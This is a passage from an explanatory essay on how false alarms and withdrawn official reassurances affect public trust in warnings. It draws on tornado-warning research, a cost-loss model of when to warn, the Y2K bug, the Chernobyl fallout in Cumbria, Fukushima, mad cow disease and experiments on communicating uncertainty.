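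These answers are partly wishful, since people like to think of themselves as prudent. In the same surveys, 44 percent said a false alarm would make them more critical of future warnings, and 55 percent said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. When people explained why they had not acted on an alert, 868 said they had judged from previous experience that they were not in danger, and 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate.

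### Why the studies disagree

People have little idea of the official false alarm ratio. Lim and colleagues' participants put the frequency of false alarms at 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, less than half the official ratio, and their estimates did not correlate with the ratio in their own county. Among Trainor and colleagues' participants, 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of their areas had an official ratio above 50 percent.

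The wording of the questions may explain part of this. Both teams asked how *frequent* false alarms were, which isn't the same as the share of warnings that prove false. A county with two warnings in five years, both false, has a false alarm ratio of 100 percent but few false alarms. Lim and colleagues' participants lived in counties that averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and about 30 percent lived in counties where every warning had been false. With so few warnings, chance can strongly affect a county's ratio, which could hide a real effect on behaviour.

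In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, the official ratio predicted whether people acted, but the ratio they perceived did not. This is hard to explain if people don't know the official ratio. They may learn from experience how often warnings are followed by harm without being able to put a number on it. Or the ratio may correlate with something else about a county that affects behaviour, such as how local broadcasters present warnings.

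Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly *more* likely to report having acted, and so were people who thought alerts were more accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms, value the alerts more and act on them more often. If so, survey questions about false alarms partly measure how closely people follow the weather.

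Residents and forecasters also count false alarms differently. Officials record one if the tornado forms outside the warned area, arrives at another time or is never confirmed. A family that sees a neighboring town in ruins would probably call that a close call and take the next warning more seriously. But even when a warning is correct, the tornado damages only a small part of the warned area. Most people who took shelter see no tornado, and some may decide the warning was false.

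When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as predicted. Another 35 percent described a warning without good cause, and some of this second group said the forecasters had lied. People in the first group can forgive a false alarm as bad luck, but those in the second may doubt the forecasters' competence or honesty. Researchers who only count false alarms don't distinguish between these reactions.

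Studies of deaths and studies of behaviour can also have different findings because a small group of people accounts for most of the deaths. If false alarms cause a few people in mobile homes to wait ten minutes before they shelter, casualties could rise even though the survey answers of a general sample hardly change. People who wait may also truthfully tell a researcher that they responded to the warning.

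Nautilus reports that a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has repeatedly gone off by mistake in Carnation, a small town in Washington State. A resident named Becker still expected to feel panic at the sound, but said, "I would have waited to try to figure out whether it was real". This fits Lindell and Perry's account, in which people who doubt a source look for confirmation before they act.

The number of false alarms and the explanation for them probably matter too. Mackie, of University College London's Warning Research Centre, writes in *False Alarms and Near Misses* that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, but repeated false alarms are more of a problem.

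False alarms probably do some harm, but people tolerate far more of them than the villagers in the fable did. The conflicting surveys make it hard to believe that most people stop listening after two or three false alarms. They don't justify dismissing the casualty figures, though, because even a small delay in responding to a tornado can be fatal.

Forecasters could reduce false alarms by issuing fewer warnings, but they would then miss more events, which also damages trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future tornado warnings.

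### When it pays to warn less often

Forecasters still have to decide how likely an event must be before they issue a warning. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, begin with the fable. Suppose that responding to a warning costs six villagers an hour's work worth $10 each, or $60 in total, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. Under the cost-loss rule, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though as many as 90 percent of his warnings could be false. Roulston and Smith suggest that his mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

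They therefore add a compliance rate, *q*, which is the probability that people act on a warning. If precautions cost *C*, the possible loss is *L* and the probability of the event is *p*, then the average cost after a warning is:

*qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*

The first term is the cost of precautions for those who comply, and the second is the expected loss for those who don't. If *q* doesn't depend on how often forecasters warn, the best threshold is still *C*/*L*. But if people comply less as false alarms increase, forecasters gain something by warning less often, because people will be more likely to comply with the warnings that remain.

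In their simplest case, every forecast probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally common, and the compliance rate equals the warning threshold. So if forecasters warn only when the chance is at least 40 percent, people heed 40 percent of the warnings. With *c* standing for *C*/*L*, the best threshold is then:

(2*c* + √(4*c*² − 6*c* + 3)) / 3

If precautions cost $100 and prevent a loss of $1,000, *c* is 0.1 and the formula gives a threshold of about 59 percent, almost six times the usual one. The table shows the average daily cost for these people, for people who always comply, and for a more tolerant group whose compliance falls more slowly.

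| How people respond | Warning threshold | Compliance | False alarm ratio | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always comply | 10% | 100% | 45% | $95 |
| They dislike false alarms | 10% | 10% | 45% | $460 |
| They dislike false alarms | 59% | 59% | 21% | $332 |
| They are more tolerant | 10% | 63% | 45% | $244 |
| They are more tolerant | 33% | 80% | 34% | $197 |

(For the more tolerant group, compliance is the threshold raised to the power 0.2, a form that Roulston and Smith also use.)

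Without warnings, the average cost would be $500. A forecaster who follows the ordinary rule with people who dislike false alarms therefore saves them only $40 a day, while one who raises the threshold to 59 percent saves them $168. Even with the more tolerant group, raising the threshold from 10 to 33 percent saves money.

These gains are smaller for rare disasters. Roulston and Smith calculate that a higher threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5 percent when confident forecasts are rare and people strongly dislike false alarms. Under those conditions, people will act only on near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can almost never give.

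The model also leaves out the trust that forecasters lose when they miss an event. In the first case, a threshold of 59 percent means that about a third of events arrive without a warning, compared with 1 percent at the ordinary threshold. If people hold those misses against the forecasters, compliance and the best threshold will both be lower than the model predicts.

Roulston and Smith acknowledge that researchers know little about how compliance depends on the threshold. LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment partly tested Roulston and Smith's advice, with discouraging results. Compliance hardly changed when the aid's threshold rose from 20 to 30 percent, and it fell at 40 percent. Forecasters who suppress warnings to protect their credibility might therefore leave people unprotected without gaining anything.

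### A 5 percent chance of a wolf

Forecasters can publish the probability and let people decide for themselves, rather than choose one threshold for everyone. But people may still treat a low probability as a failed prediction if the event doesn't happen. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story on an internet forum, the villagers run out, find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, although he had given only a 5 percent chance.

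Under Roulston and Smith's assumptions, the villagers should have stayed in bed, because a 5 percent risk is below their threshold of 10 percent. But they were wrong to conclude much about the boy from two quiet nights. Suppose a villager thinks it equally likely that the boy's estimates are exactly right and that there are no wolves at all. Two quiet nights should lower the villager's belief that the boy is right from 50 percent to about 47 percent. After 20 quiet nights it should still be about 26 percent, because a boy who is right about the risk would see 20 quiet nights in a row more than a third of the time. Mackie compares warnings to fire insurance, which people don't regret buying just because their house hasn't burned down.

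In Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues' *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (2022), 489 students trusted tornado forecasts most when the forecasts included a percentage. However, people may decide not to act when the percentage is low. In an experiment in *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024), some participants saw probabilities and others saw an ordinary warning for any place with at least a 10 percent chance of a tornado. Those who saw probabilities made better decisions about shelter when the chance was high and worse ones when it was low, so they did no better overall. They did do better overall when the ordinary warning had a 30 percent cut-off.

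### When a warning prevents the harm

A warning that leads people to remove a danger can look like a false alarm, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. This is the prevention problem. Tornado warnings are different because taking shelter does not stop the tornado, so people can check afterwards whether it came.

The best-known example is the year 2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest payments or expiry dates. During the 1990s engineers warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide finding and fixing the faults. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

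They had a serious argument. Some countries, including Italy, had prepared much less and also had few serious failures. If the danger had been as great as the strongest warnings implied, those countries should have suffered more.

However, countries that did little about the Y2K bug often depended less on old computer systems and could use software that engineers elsewhere had already repaired. Some faults were also missed, including one that caused a hospital laboratory in England to give more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. So the bug was real, although some of the money spent on it was probably wasted and predictions of a general collapse were far too confident.

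The quiet New Year's Day in 2000 was weak evidence about whether the Y2K warning was right. Suppose a listener thought there was a 50 percent chance that the bug would cause a disaster if nobody acted, and an 80 percent chance that repairs would prevent it. After a quiet day, the listener should still think there is a 44 percent chance that the warning was right. If nobody had repaired anything, the same quiet day would have proved the warning wrong.

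Better evidence about the Y2K bug came from engineers who had set computers' clocks forward before the repairs and watched what failed. Most of the public never saw those tests. They saw that the repairs were expensive and that 1 January 2000 was an ordinary day.

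## Withdrawn reassurances: radiation and mad cow disease

Critics accused the Y2K engineers of exaggerating a danger, but officials can also understate one and later have to withdraw a reassurance. British officials did so after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 and again over mad cow disease, as did Japanese officials over the nuclear plant at Fukushima. In all three cases people lost trust in the authorities. It is harder to tell whether they stopped believing official warnings or only reassurances.

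### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic proposed the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Slovic and his colleagues had shown people 45 statements about how a nuclear power plant was run and asked how much each would change their trust in its managers. Some statements were favourable, such as that the plant kept good records, and others were unfavourable, such as that it kept poor records.

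*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reanalysed the answers. On a scale of up to 7 points in each direction, the average unfavourable statement lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average favourable one raised it by 3.07. News of deception, such as falsified records, a covered-up problem or a lie to the government, was among the most damaging. Participants reacted much more mildly to a serious accident that the plant had brought under control. A local board with the power to close the plant raised trust the most.

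Slovic thought bad news has more effect than good news partly because it usually comes as a distinct event, such as an accident or a lie, while safe operation is a long run of days on which nothing happens.

Losing trust faster than gaining it may also be rational. Suppose a listener is 70 percent sure that a company is honest. Inspectors have a 1 percent chance each year of finding falsified records at an honest company and a 20 percent chance at a dishonest one. By Bayes' rule, a clean year should raise the listener's trust from 70 to 74 percent, while finding falsified records should cut it to 10 percent. The company would then need about 14 clean years to return to 70 percent.

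### When good news counts for more

Later researchers found that the asymmetry depends on what people already think. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran two surveys about the nuclear and food industries. After both good and bad news, people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did. Those who distrusted nuclear power also found bad news about it more informative than good news.

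Slovic had asked about nuclear power, which many people already disliked, so the bad news may have had more effect because it confirmed their opinion. White and Eiser (2005) tested this in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* by attributing the same kinds of news to either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed more favourably. Bad news still had more effect than good news for nuclear power, but good news had more effect for pharmaceuticals.

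The effect on trust also depended on whether the news was about a single event or a policy. In the nuclear case, a good event raised trust by 0.83 points on a three-point scale and a bad one lowered it by 1.55. Good and bad news about policies, which affect many future events, had nearly equal effects (1.69 and 1.68 points). An agency that has lost trust may therefore gain more by changing its rules than by publicising one success.

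In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food. Those with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit their views. But among people with intermediate attitudes, bad news had more effect than good news. This group is especially important when a technology is new, because most people have not yet made up their minds.

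### Missing a danger or raising a false alarm

Slovic's statements mixed accidents, lies and poor management, so they don't show whether wrongly calling something safe does more damage than wrongly calling it dangerous. Eiser and White tested this with eight invented events at a nuclear plant. In each, the managers treated a situation as dangerous or safe, were right or wrong, and told the public or kept quiet.

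Trust rose by an average of 0.37 points when the managers had assumed danger and fell by about 0.96 when they had assumed safety. (Eiser and White print the second figure as −1.96, but their other averages imply −0.96.) Whether the managers were right made no significant difference overall. An openly admitted false alarm raised trust more than an openly reported correct warning did. Trust fell most when managers missed a danger and hid the mistake, and much less when they admitted it.

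*The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) combined seven studies by two research teams. Accuracy, caution and openness all mattered, and together they explained an average of 43 percent of the variation in trust. But there was only weak and contradictory evidence that any of these qualities changes how much the others matter. So although a missed danger and a cover-up each reduce trust, it is doubtful that together they do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

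One expert's mistake can also reduce trust in other experts. In another of Eiser and White's studies, when a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants trusted that doctor much less and doctors in general somewhat less.

All of these participants read about invented events and reported how their trust would change. They did not then receive a warning from the same managers, so the studies don't show whether they would have believed one.

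### What a warning from a reassuring source is worth

In theory, whether people heed later warnings depends on why they think the reassurance was wrong. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a product is dangerous, then hears from one of three kinds of source. The first is right 90 percent of the time, whether the product is safe or dangerous. The second is reluctant to admit danger, and warns about only 40 percent of dangerous products and 5 percent of safe ones. The third is guessing. The table shows how likely the listener should think it is that the product is dangerous after hearing from each source.

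| The source | After a warning | After a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 50% | 1% |
| Reluctant to admit danger | 47% | 7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |

If people learn that a source is reluctant to admit danger, they should therefore trust its warnings almost as much as before, but its reassurances far less. If they decide instead that the source knows nothing, they have no reason to trust its warnings either. A regulator that never reports bad news invites the suspicion that it is reluctant to admit danger, much as an advisor who kept naming the same colour invited suspicion in Kamijo and colleagues' game.

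People do seem readier to believe bad news than good. *Better Negative than Positive?* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) found in three investigations that people had more confidence in research that pointed to a health risk than in research that pointed to little risk, and that their confidence grew with the size of the risk. This preference for bad news did not depend on the source's credibility, so even a source with a poor reputation may be believed when it reports a danger. But the sources in these studies had not recently withdrawn a reassurance, and the result might be different for a source that had.

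### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and other upland areas of Britain. The government said there was no risk to health. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food measured 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb. This was 50 percent above the level at which the ministry was meant to act, but the ministry did not ban the movement and slaughter of sheep until 20 June.

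The ministry said the ban would last three weeks, but on 24 July it made the ban indefinite. The last farms were not free of restrictions until 1 June 2012. Nisbet says restrictions initially affected about 9,000 farms across the United Kingdom, while the sociologist Brian Wynne says over 4,000.

The three-week estimate was a sensible calculation, but government scientists wrongly expected the soil to lock up the caesium, as lowland clay does. Lambs excrete about half of their caesium every 12 days, so a lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram should fall below the limit of 1,000 in a week and reach about 450 in three, as long as it takes in no more. The hills have acid, peaty soil, from which grass kept absorbing caesium, so the lambs took in more as they grazed.

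For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne and his colleagues interviewed Cumbrian hill farmers about the scientists. After the first reversal, the scientists still expected contamination to fall soon and advised farmers to keep their lambs until then. Some farmers did, and they ran short of grass and lost compensation because they had not sold within the required period. These farmers still followed advice after the reversal, but doing so cost them money and gave them a stronger reason to distrust later advice.

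Many farmers accused the scientists of conspiring with the government, which they thought wanted to get rid of hill farming. They also called the scientists arrogant and ignorant. As Wynne points out, these charges contradict each other if taken literally, because the first implies that the scientists knew how long the contamination would last and the second implies that they did not. The scientists had given farmers grounds for the second charge. One suggested feeding the sheep straw, which hill sheep won't eat. Others fenced sheep into plots for an experiment, although the farmers had warned that fenced sheep would lose condition. The scientists later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

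The farmers were especially sceptical when scientists said that the nuclear complex at Sellafield, a few miles from the worst-affected farms, was not to blame. The scientists had a good argument based on the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which gives a rough age because caesium-134 decays much faster. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in typical older material from Sellafield. But many farmers remembered a 1957 reactor fire at the site, then called Windscale, and the secrecy that followed, and they talked about the fire when Wynne's team asked why they doubted the ratio.

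The farmers were partly right. Scientists later acknowledged that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

This looks like distrust of reassurance, since the farmers rejected a claim that a nearby plant was harmless and suspected a worse danger than officials would admit. But some also came to doubt the measurements behind the restrictions. One farmer said that 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the radiation test, but only three failed when the official tested them again. Seeing results change like this may lead a farmer to doubt failed tests as well as clean ones.

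Wynne's interviews explain the farmers' reasoning well, but the paper doesn't count how many held each view, and there was no comparable group unaffected by the reversals. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical Times Higher Education review of a book that discusses the study, calls it hardly surprising that people interviewed after a local environmental problem distrusted experts. The farmers also had decades of grievances about Sellafield, which they had mostly kept to themselves because relatives and neighbours worked there.

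The farmers distrusted the central government throughout the 26 years, but according to Nisbet they came to trust local officials and a nearby research institute whose staff spoke plainly and admitted uncertainty. They also accepted surveys in which officials tested every sheep within a day of its leaving the hills and could then free the farm from restrictions. So they could accept a reassurance if it came from people they knew and rested on measurements they had watched.

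### Fukushima and the word "meltdown"

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The next day an official of Japan's nuclear regulator told reporters that a reactor core might be melting, and the regulator soon replaced him as its spokesman. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), spoke only of damage to the cores. On 15 May TEPCO announced that the core of reactor 1 had melted down by about 6:50 a.m. on 12 March, according to Fukushima Medical University's *FUKUSHIMA Lives on the Line*.

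In 2016 the public learned that TEPCO could have identified a meltdown within three days if its staff had followed the company's own manual, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A panel of three lawyers appointed by TEPCO then found that Masataka Shimizu, its president in 2011, had told employees not to use the word "meltdown". The Japan Times (2016) reported that the panel thought government pressure was highly likely. Leading politicians of the party in power in 2011 denied it.

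According to *DPJ leaders deny urging cover-up of Fukushima meltdown*, the panel thought it would be hard to call the delay a deliberate cover-up, because TEPCO had published radiation readings from inside the reactors. But Naomi Hirose, who had since become TEPCO's president, told reporters, "I would say it was a coverup," according to The Toronto Star's *Japanese utility admits to ‘coverup’ during Fukushima nuclear meltdown* (2016). The panel's defence would satisfy a nuclear engineer, who could have worked out from the readings what was happening, but most people relied on TEPCO to interpret them.

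### The limit for school grounds

In April 2011 Japan's education and science ministry decided that children in Fukushima could use school grounds where they might receive up to 20 millisieverts of radiation a year. A millisievert measures a dose by its likely harm to the body. The usual limit for the public was 1 millisievert. Because the ministry raised the limit only after the nuclear accident, parents could reasonably suspect that it had chosen the new limit to match the contamination.

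Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety specialist who had advised the cabinet since 16 March, resigned on 29 April over the 20-millisievert limit. He considered that dose extremely high even for an emergency and objected to its use for an ordinary school year, according to The Asia-Pacific Journal's *20 Millisieverts for Children and Kosako Toshiso’s Resignation* (2011). By then 34,000 people and 800 groups had signed a petition for a lower limit. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a US medical group, estimated that a year at this dose would give a child a 1 in 200 chance of cancer, Time reported.

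Kosako also criticised the government for delaying the release of forecasts of where the radiation would spread. The head of Japan's Meteorological Society said that publishing all the forecasts risked causing panic. In The Asia-Pacific Journal's *Japan’s government faces looming crisis over ‘whack-a-mole’ nuclear policies*, a parent named Sasaki described how the assurance that schools were safe passed from regulators to the government, then to Fukushima and finally to head teachers. "That's when I knew it was time to get my kids out of school," Sasaki said.

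In late May the ministry said it would aim to keep children's exposure at school to 1 millisievert a year and help pay to remove contaminated soil. The new policy made children safer but also made the earlier limit look indefensible. Parents who had accepted the ministry's first reassurance had more reason to feel misled than those who had ignored it.

### How far distrust spread in Japan

MEXT (2013) compared polls from before and after the 3/11 disasters and concluded that trust in scientists had declined. According to *Public trust in scientists plummeted after 3/11 disasters*, 15.2 percent of people called scientists untrustworthy or probably untrustworthy, up from about 5 percent a year earlier. "Plummeted" is an exaggeration, since the great majority still did not call scientists untrustworthy.

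In its white paper, the ministry blamed the decline in trust on scientists' failure to predict the tsunami and their underestimate of the plant's vulnerability. Elsewhere it acknowledged that scientists had given the public conflicting advice about radiation. These are failures of competence and coordination. But the ministry had itself set the disputed limit for schools, so it was not a neutral judge of why people had lost trust.

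*Examining Public Trust in Risk-Managing Organizations After a Major Disaster* compares surveys of 1,192 people in 2008 and 1,138 in 2012, and criticises the method behind the white paper's conclusion. Trust fell in organisations that dealt with earthquakes and nuclear accidents, but it held steady or rose for many other hazards. Most Japanese people therefore seem to have limited their distrust largely to the subject on which the authorities had failed. Other events in the four years between the surveys could also have affected the results.

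Opposition to nuclear power in Japan kept growing in the year after the accident. *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy* (Pew Research Center, 2012) reports that 44 percent of Japanese people wanted their country to rely less on nuclear power soon after the disaster, and 70 percent did a year later. During that year, people learned a great deal about both the damage and how officials had handled the disaster, and the polls can't show how much each contributed to the increase.

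Support has since recovered. In a February 2023 poll by the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper, 51 percent of respondents favoured restarting idle reactors, the first majority since the accident. Energy prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, so people may have wanted the electricity without trusting the operators any more than before.

Distrust of TEPCO has lasted longer. In 2025, before the company restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the Niigata prefectural government surveyed residents. About 60 percent thought the conditions for a restart had not been met, and nearly 70 percent were worried about TEPCO running the plant. The survey took place 14 years after the accident, about as long as the hypothetical company in the earlier calculation needed to regain its reputation after one case of falsified records.

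### Mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. In 1989 a committee of scientists advised the government that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement proved wrong. Ministers and officials often repeated the reassurance without the warning. The government banned the most dangerous tissues, such as brain and spinal cord, from human food.

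In May 1990 a cat died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE could pass between species. Some schools stopped serving beef. The government's chief medical officer said that everyone could safely eat British beef, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. The government kept reassuring the public for nearly six years, even though its inspectors found in 1995 that some slaughterhouses were leaving pieces of spinal cord on carcasses.

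On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament about ten unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in young people. They had most likely caught it from cattle with BSE before the ban on dangerous tissues. The European Union banned exports of British beef within a week. Nisbet puts the eventual toll at 178 human deaths and more than four million slaughtered cattle.

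An official inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. It found that ministers and officials had believed the risk to people was remote and had played it down because they feared an irrational scare. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance a mistake and concluded that the public had felt betrayed when the truth came out.

The public thus treated a sincere error as dishonesty, which was partly fair. A minister who believes the risk is small can still mislead people by not saying how uncertain that belief is, and the hamburger was meant to calm people rather than inform them. In the earlier table's terms, the government looked like a source reluctant to admit danger, and the inquiry's findings support that description.

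### Did it turn people against genetically modified food?

GM food reached British shops just as this reassurance collapsed, and critics soon compared it to BSE. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999) presented the two as the same kind of controversy, in which regulators had too narrow a remit and experts misunderstood what worried the public. In both cases officials said there was no evidence that a food was harmful, and after 1996 people knew that this might not mean it was safe.

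The timing fits less well, because opposition to GM food should have appeared sooner if BSE alone had caused it. Two supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled GM tomato purée in February 1996, and it sold well for more than two years after the BSE announcement. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey in the autumn of 1996, about two-thirds of Britons with a definite view supported GM food. By 1999, fewer than half did.

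Several other events may also have contributed to public distrust of GM food. American companies began shipping GM soya mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and his institute suspended him. Newspapers ran a fierce campaign against GM food early in 1999. The memory of BSE may have made people quicker to believe these alarms and slower to believe the official replies, but if so, it was a contributing cause rather than the main one.

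Comparisons between countries also count against a simple link between BSE and opposition to GM food. In 1996, only about three in ten Austrians with a definite view supported GM food, a far smaller share than in Britain, which had by far the most BSE. Yet Austria did not find BSE in its own cattle until 2001. Austrians could have learned from Britain's experience, but probably not more than the British did.

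In a 2001 report for the European Commission, Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues described 55 focus groups on GM crops and food in five European countries. Participants often brought up BSE, mostly as a typical example of how officials behave rather than as the event that had destroyed their trust. Taylor-Gooby, in *Social Divisions of Trust*, likewise describes how people have generally become less deferential and more sceptical about official judgements. If trust was already declining for other reasons, BSE may have given people a vivid example of something they already believed.

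Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey supports this caution. People with firm views on GM food interpreted events to fit those views, so an opponent who cites BSE may have formed that opinion for other reasons, such as dislike of large companies. BSE probably made official reassurance about GM food less effective, but there is little evidence that it created the opposition.

### Whether people heeded the next warning

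In these cases people mainly stopped believing claims of safety. Cumbrian farmers suspected that Sellafield was worse than officials admitted, Fukushima parents took their children out of school, and British shoppers listened to critics of GM food. All of them became more cautious. This fits the idea that people learn which way a source is biased and discount its claims in that direction.

But these cases rarely show whether people would heed an official warning, because the frightening claims often came from someone else. If a parent believed Kosako instead of the ministry, or a shopper believed Pusztai instead of the government, we still don't know whether they would have believed a warning from the ministry or the government. In Gretton and colleagues' experiment, reminding people that experts had understated the danger of COVID-19 did not make them more willing to take precautions.

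Britain came closest to a test in December 1997, when the government banned the sale of beef on the bone after scientific advisers found that BSE might be present in bone marrow and in nerve tissue near the backbone. This time the government put the risk at a 5 percent chance that one person would catch the disease from such meat in the following year. Many shoppers rushed to buy ribs and T-bone steaks before the ban took effect, and some butchers and restaurants openly defied it.

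People might have ignored this warning because they no longer trusted anything the agriculture ministry said about beef. But they could also have believed it and ignored it anyway, because one expected death in 20 years among tens of millions of people is a risk small enough that most would accept it to keep eating steak. Many were angry that the government, having once told them to eat beef when it was dangerous, would not let them decide for themselves now that it was almost safe.

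## Which ways of communicating reduce the loss of trust

The British government had already lost much of the public's trust by the time it put a number on the risk from beef on the bone. Since 2020, researchers have run trials to find out whether experts can lose less trust when their advice changes. Most test what experts might say beforehand about how unsure they are or the chance that their advice will change. A few test how experts should talk about their mistakes afterwards.

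### Telling people to expect changes

Telling people in advance that advice is likely to change, and why, should reduce the loss of trust, because they have less reason to doubt an expert for making a change they would expect a good expert to make.

After their experiment on reminders of changed COVID-19 advice, Gretton and colleagues tested forewarning on 1,399 Americans in November and December 2020. Some participants first read a 98-word message explaining that scientists keep replacing the best available evidence with better evidence. It asked them to imagine being a health authority that had to keep changing its recommendations because it wanted to follow the best science. All participants, including those who had not seen the message, then read passages much like those in the earlier experiment, stressing either change or consistency. The table gives their average ratings of public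 health authorities on seven-point scales, and their intention to get vaccinated on a five-point scale.

| Forewarning | What the passages stressed | Expertise | Trustworthiness | Intention to get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Consistency | 5.30 | 5.17 | 3.81 |
| No | Change | 4.91 | 4.80 | 3.62 |
| Yes | Consistency | 5.01 | 4.98 | 3.79 |
| Yes | Change | 5.09 | 5.08 | 3.87 |

Reading about changes without the message lowered ratings of expertise by 0.39 points and of trustworthiness by 0.38 points, after small statistical adjustments, but neither rating fell when the message was included. Vaccination intentions followed the same pattern, but that analysis was exploratory and the result was only just statistically significant.

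Forewarning closed the gap in perceived expertise partly by making consistent authorities seem less expert. Among people who read that the advice had stayed the same, forewarning lowered expertise ratings from 5.30 to 5.01, and people also reported taking fewer precautions against the virus. Among people who read that the advice had changed, it raised ratings by only 0.18 points, not quite a statistically significant change. Perhaps people who have just learned that good advice improves over time think less of authorities whose advice stays the same.

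An agency therefore has to consider how likely its advice is to change. If the averages are accurate, forewarning lowers perceived expertise by 0.29 points when the advice stays the same and raises it by 0.18 when the advice changes, so it helps on balance only if the chance of a change is above about 62 percent. The threshold is about 40 percent for trustworthiness and about 7 percent for vaccination intentions. These figures are rough, but they suggest that forewarning suits advice about a new virus better than advice about smoking.

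As in their earlier experiment, all the changes were towards more caution, so the trial doesn't show whether forewarning would protect experts who withdraw a warning. Gretton and colleagues think people might judge experts more kindly for starting out too cautious, but might also dislike any change. The forewarning also came from researchers. People might dismiss it as an excuse if it came from the officials who were changing their advice, so Gretton and colleagues suggest having one person forewarn the public and another announce the change.

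Nobody appears to have published a replication. The closest parallel is *Sustaining positive perceptions of science in the face of conflicting health information* (2023), a survey experiment with a national sample of 1,604 American adults. Before seeing conflicting health news, some participants read one of three messages about how scientific discovery works. One used an analogy, one used personal testimony and one prepared readers for faulty criticisms of science. All three led people to view science more favourably and to argue less with what they read, and the testimony worked slightly better than the others. These outcomes are close to the content of the messages, so they are weak evidence that people would be more willing to follow later advice.

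### Saying how uncertain the evidence is

Experts can also say how uncertain a claim is, so that people are less surprised if it proves wrong. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment in which 328 British adults were asked to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. In one version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60 percent effective and said it would allow the government to lift restrictions. In the other, the representative said it was between 50 and 70 percent effective, explained that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and said only that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40 percent effective.

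The two groups trusted the representative equally at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version, and they ended up about a third of a standard deviation lower than the other group (d = 0.34). Their intention to get vaccinated also fell more, though the final gap was smaller (d = 0.20) and not quite statistically significant.

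The cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40 percent lay outside its stated range, but it did less damage. However, the confident representative had also made a promise about restrictions, so the trial can't show whether people responded to the missing range or the broken promise.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns separated the two in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* by changing little except the range. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 people in the UK a manufacturer's estimate of either a vaccine's effectiveness or its rate of serious side effects. Some saw only the estimate, some saw it with a range, and some also read why nobody could give an exact figure. An update then put the true figure at the bad end of the range. For example, serious side effects turned out to affect 6 people in 10,000, not the estimated 2.

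Adding a range did not make people less willing to be vaccinated at first. The only drawback was that people who read a range for side effects with an explanation rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale, perhaps because the explanation mentioned that side effects might emerge later. After the update, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to be vaccinated than those who had seen a single figure. The difference for side effects was in the same direction but not quite significant. The researchers did not analyse trust in whoever gave the estimate, and they made sure that the bad news fell within the range.

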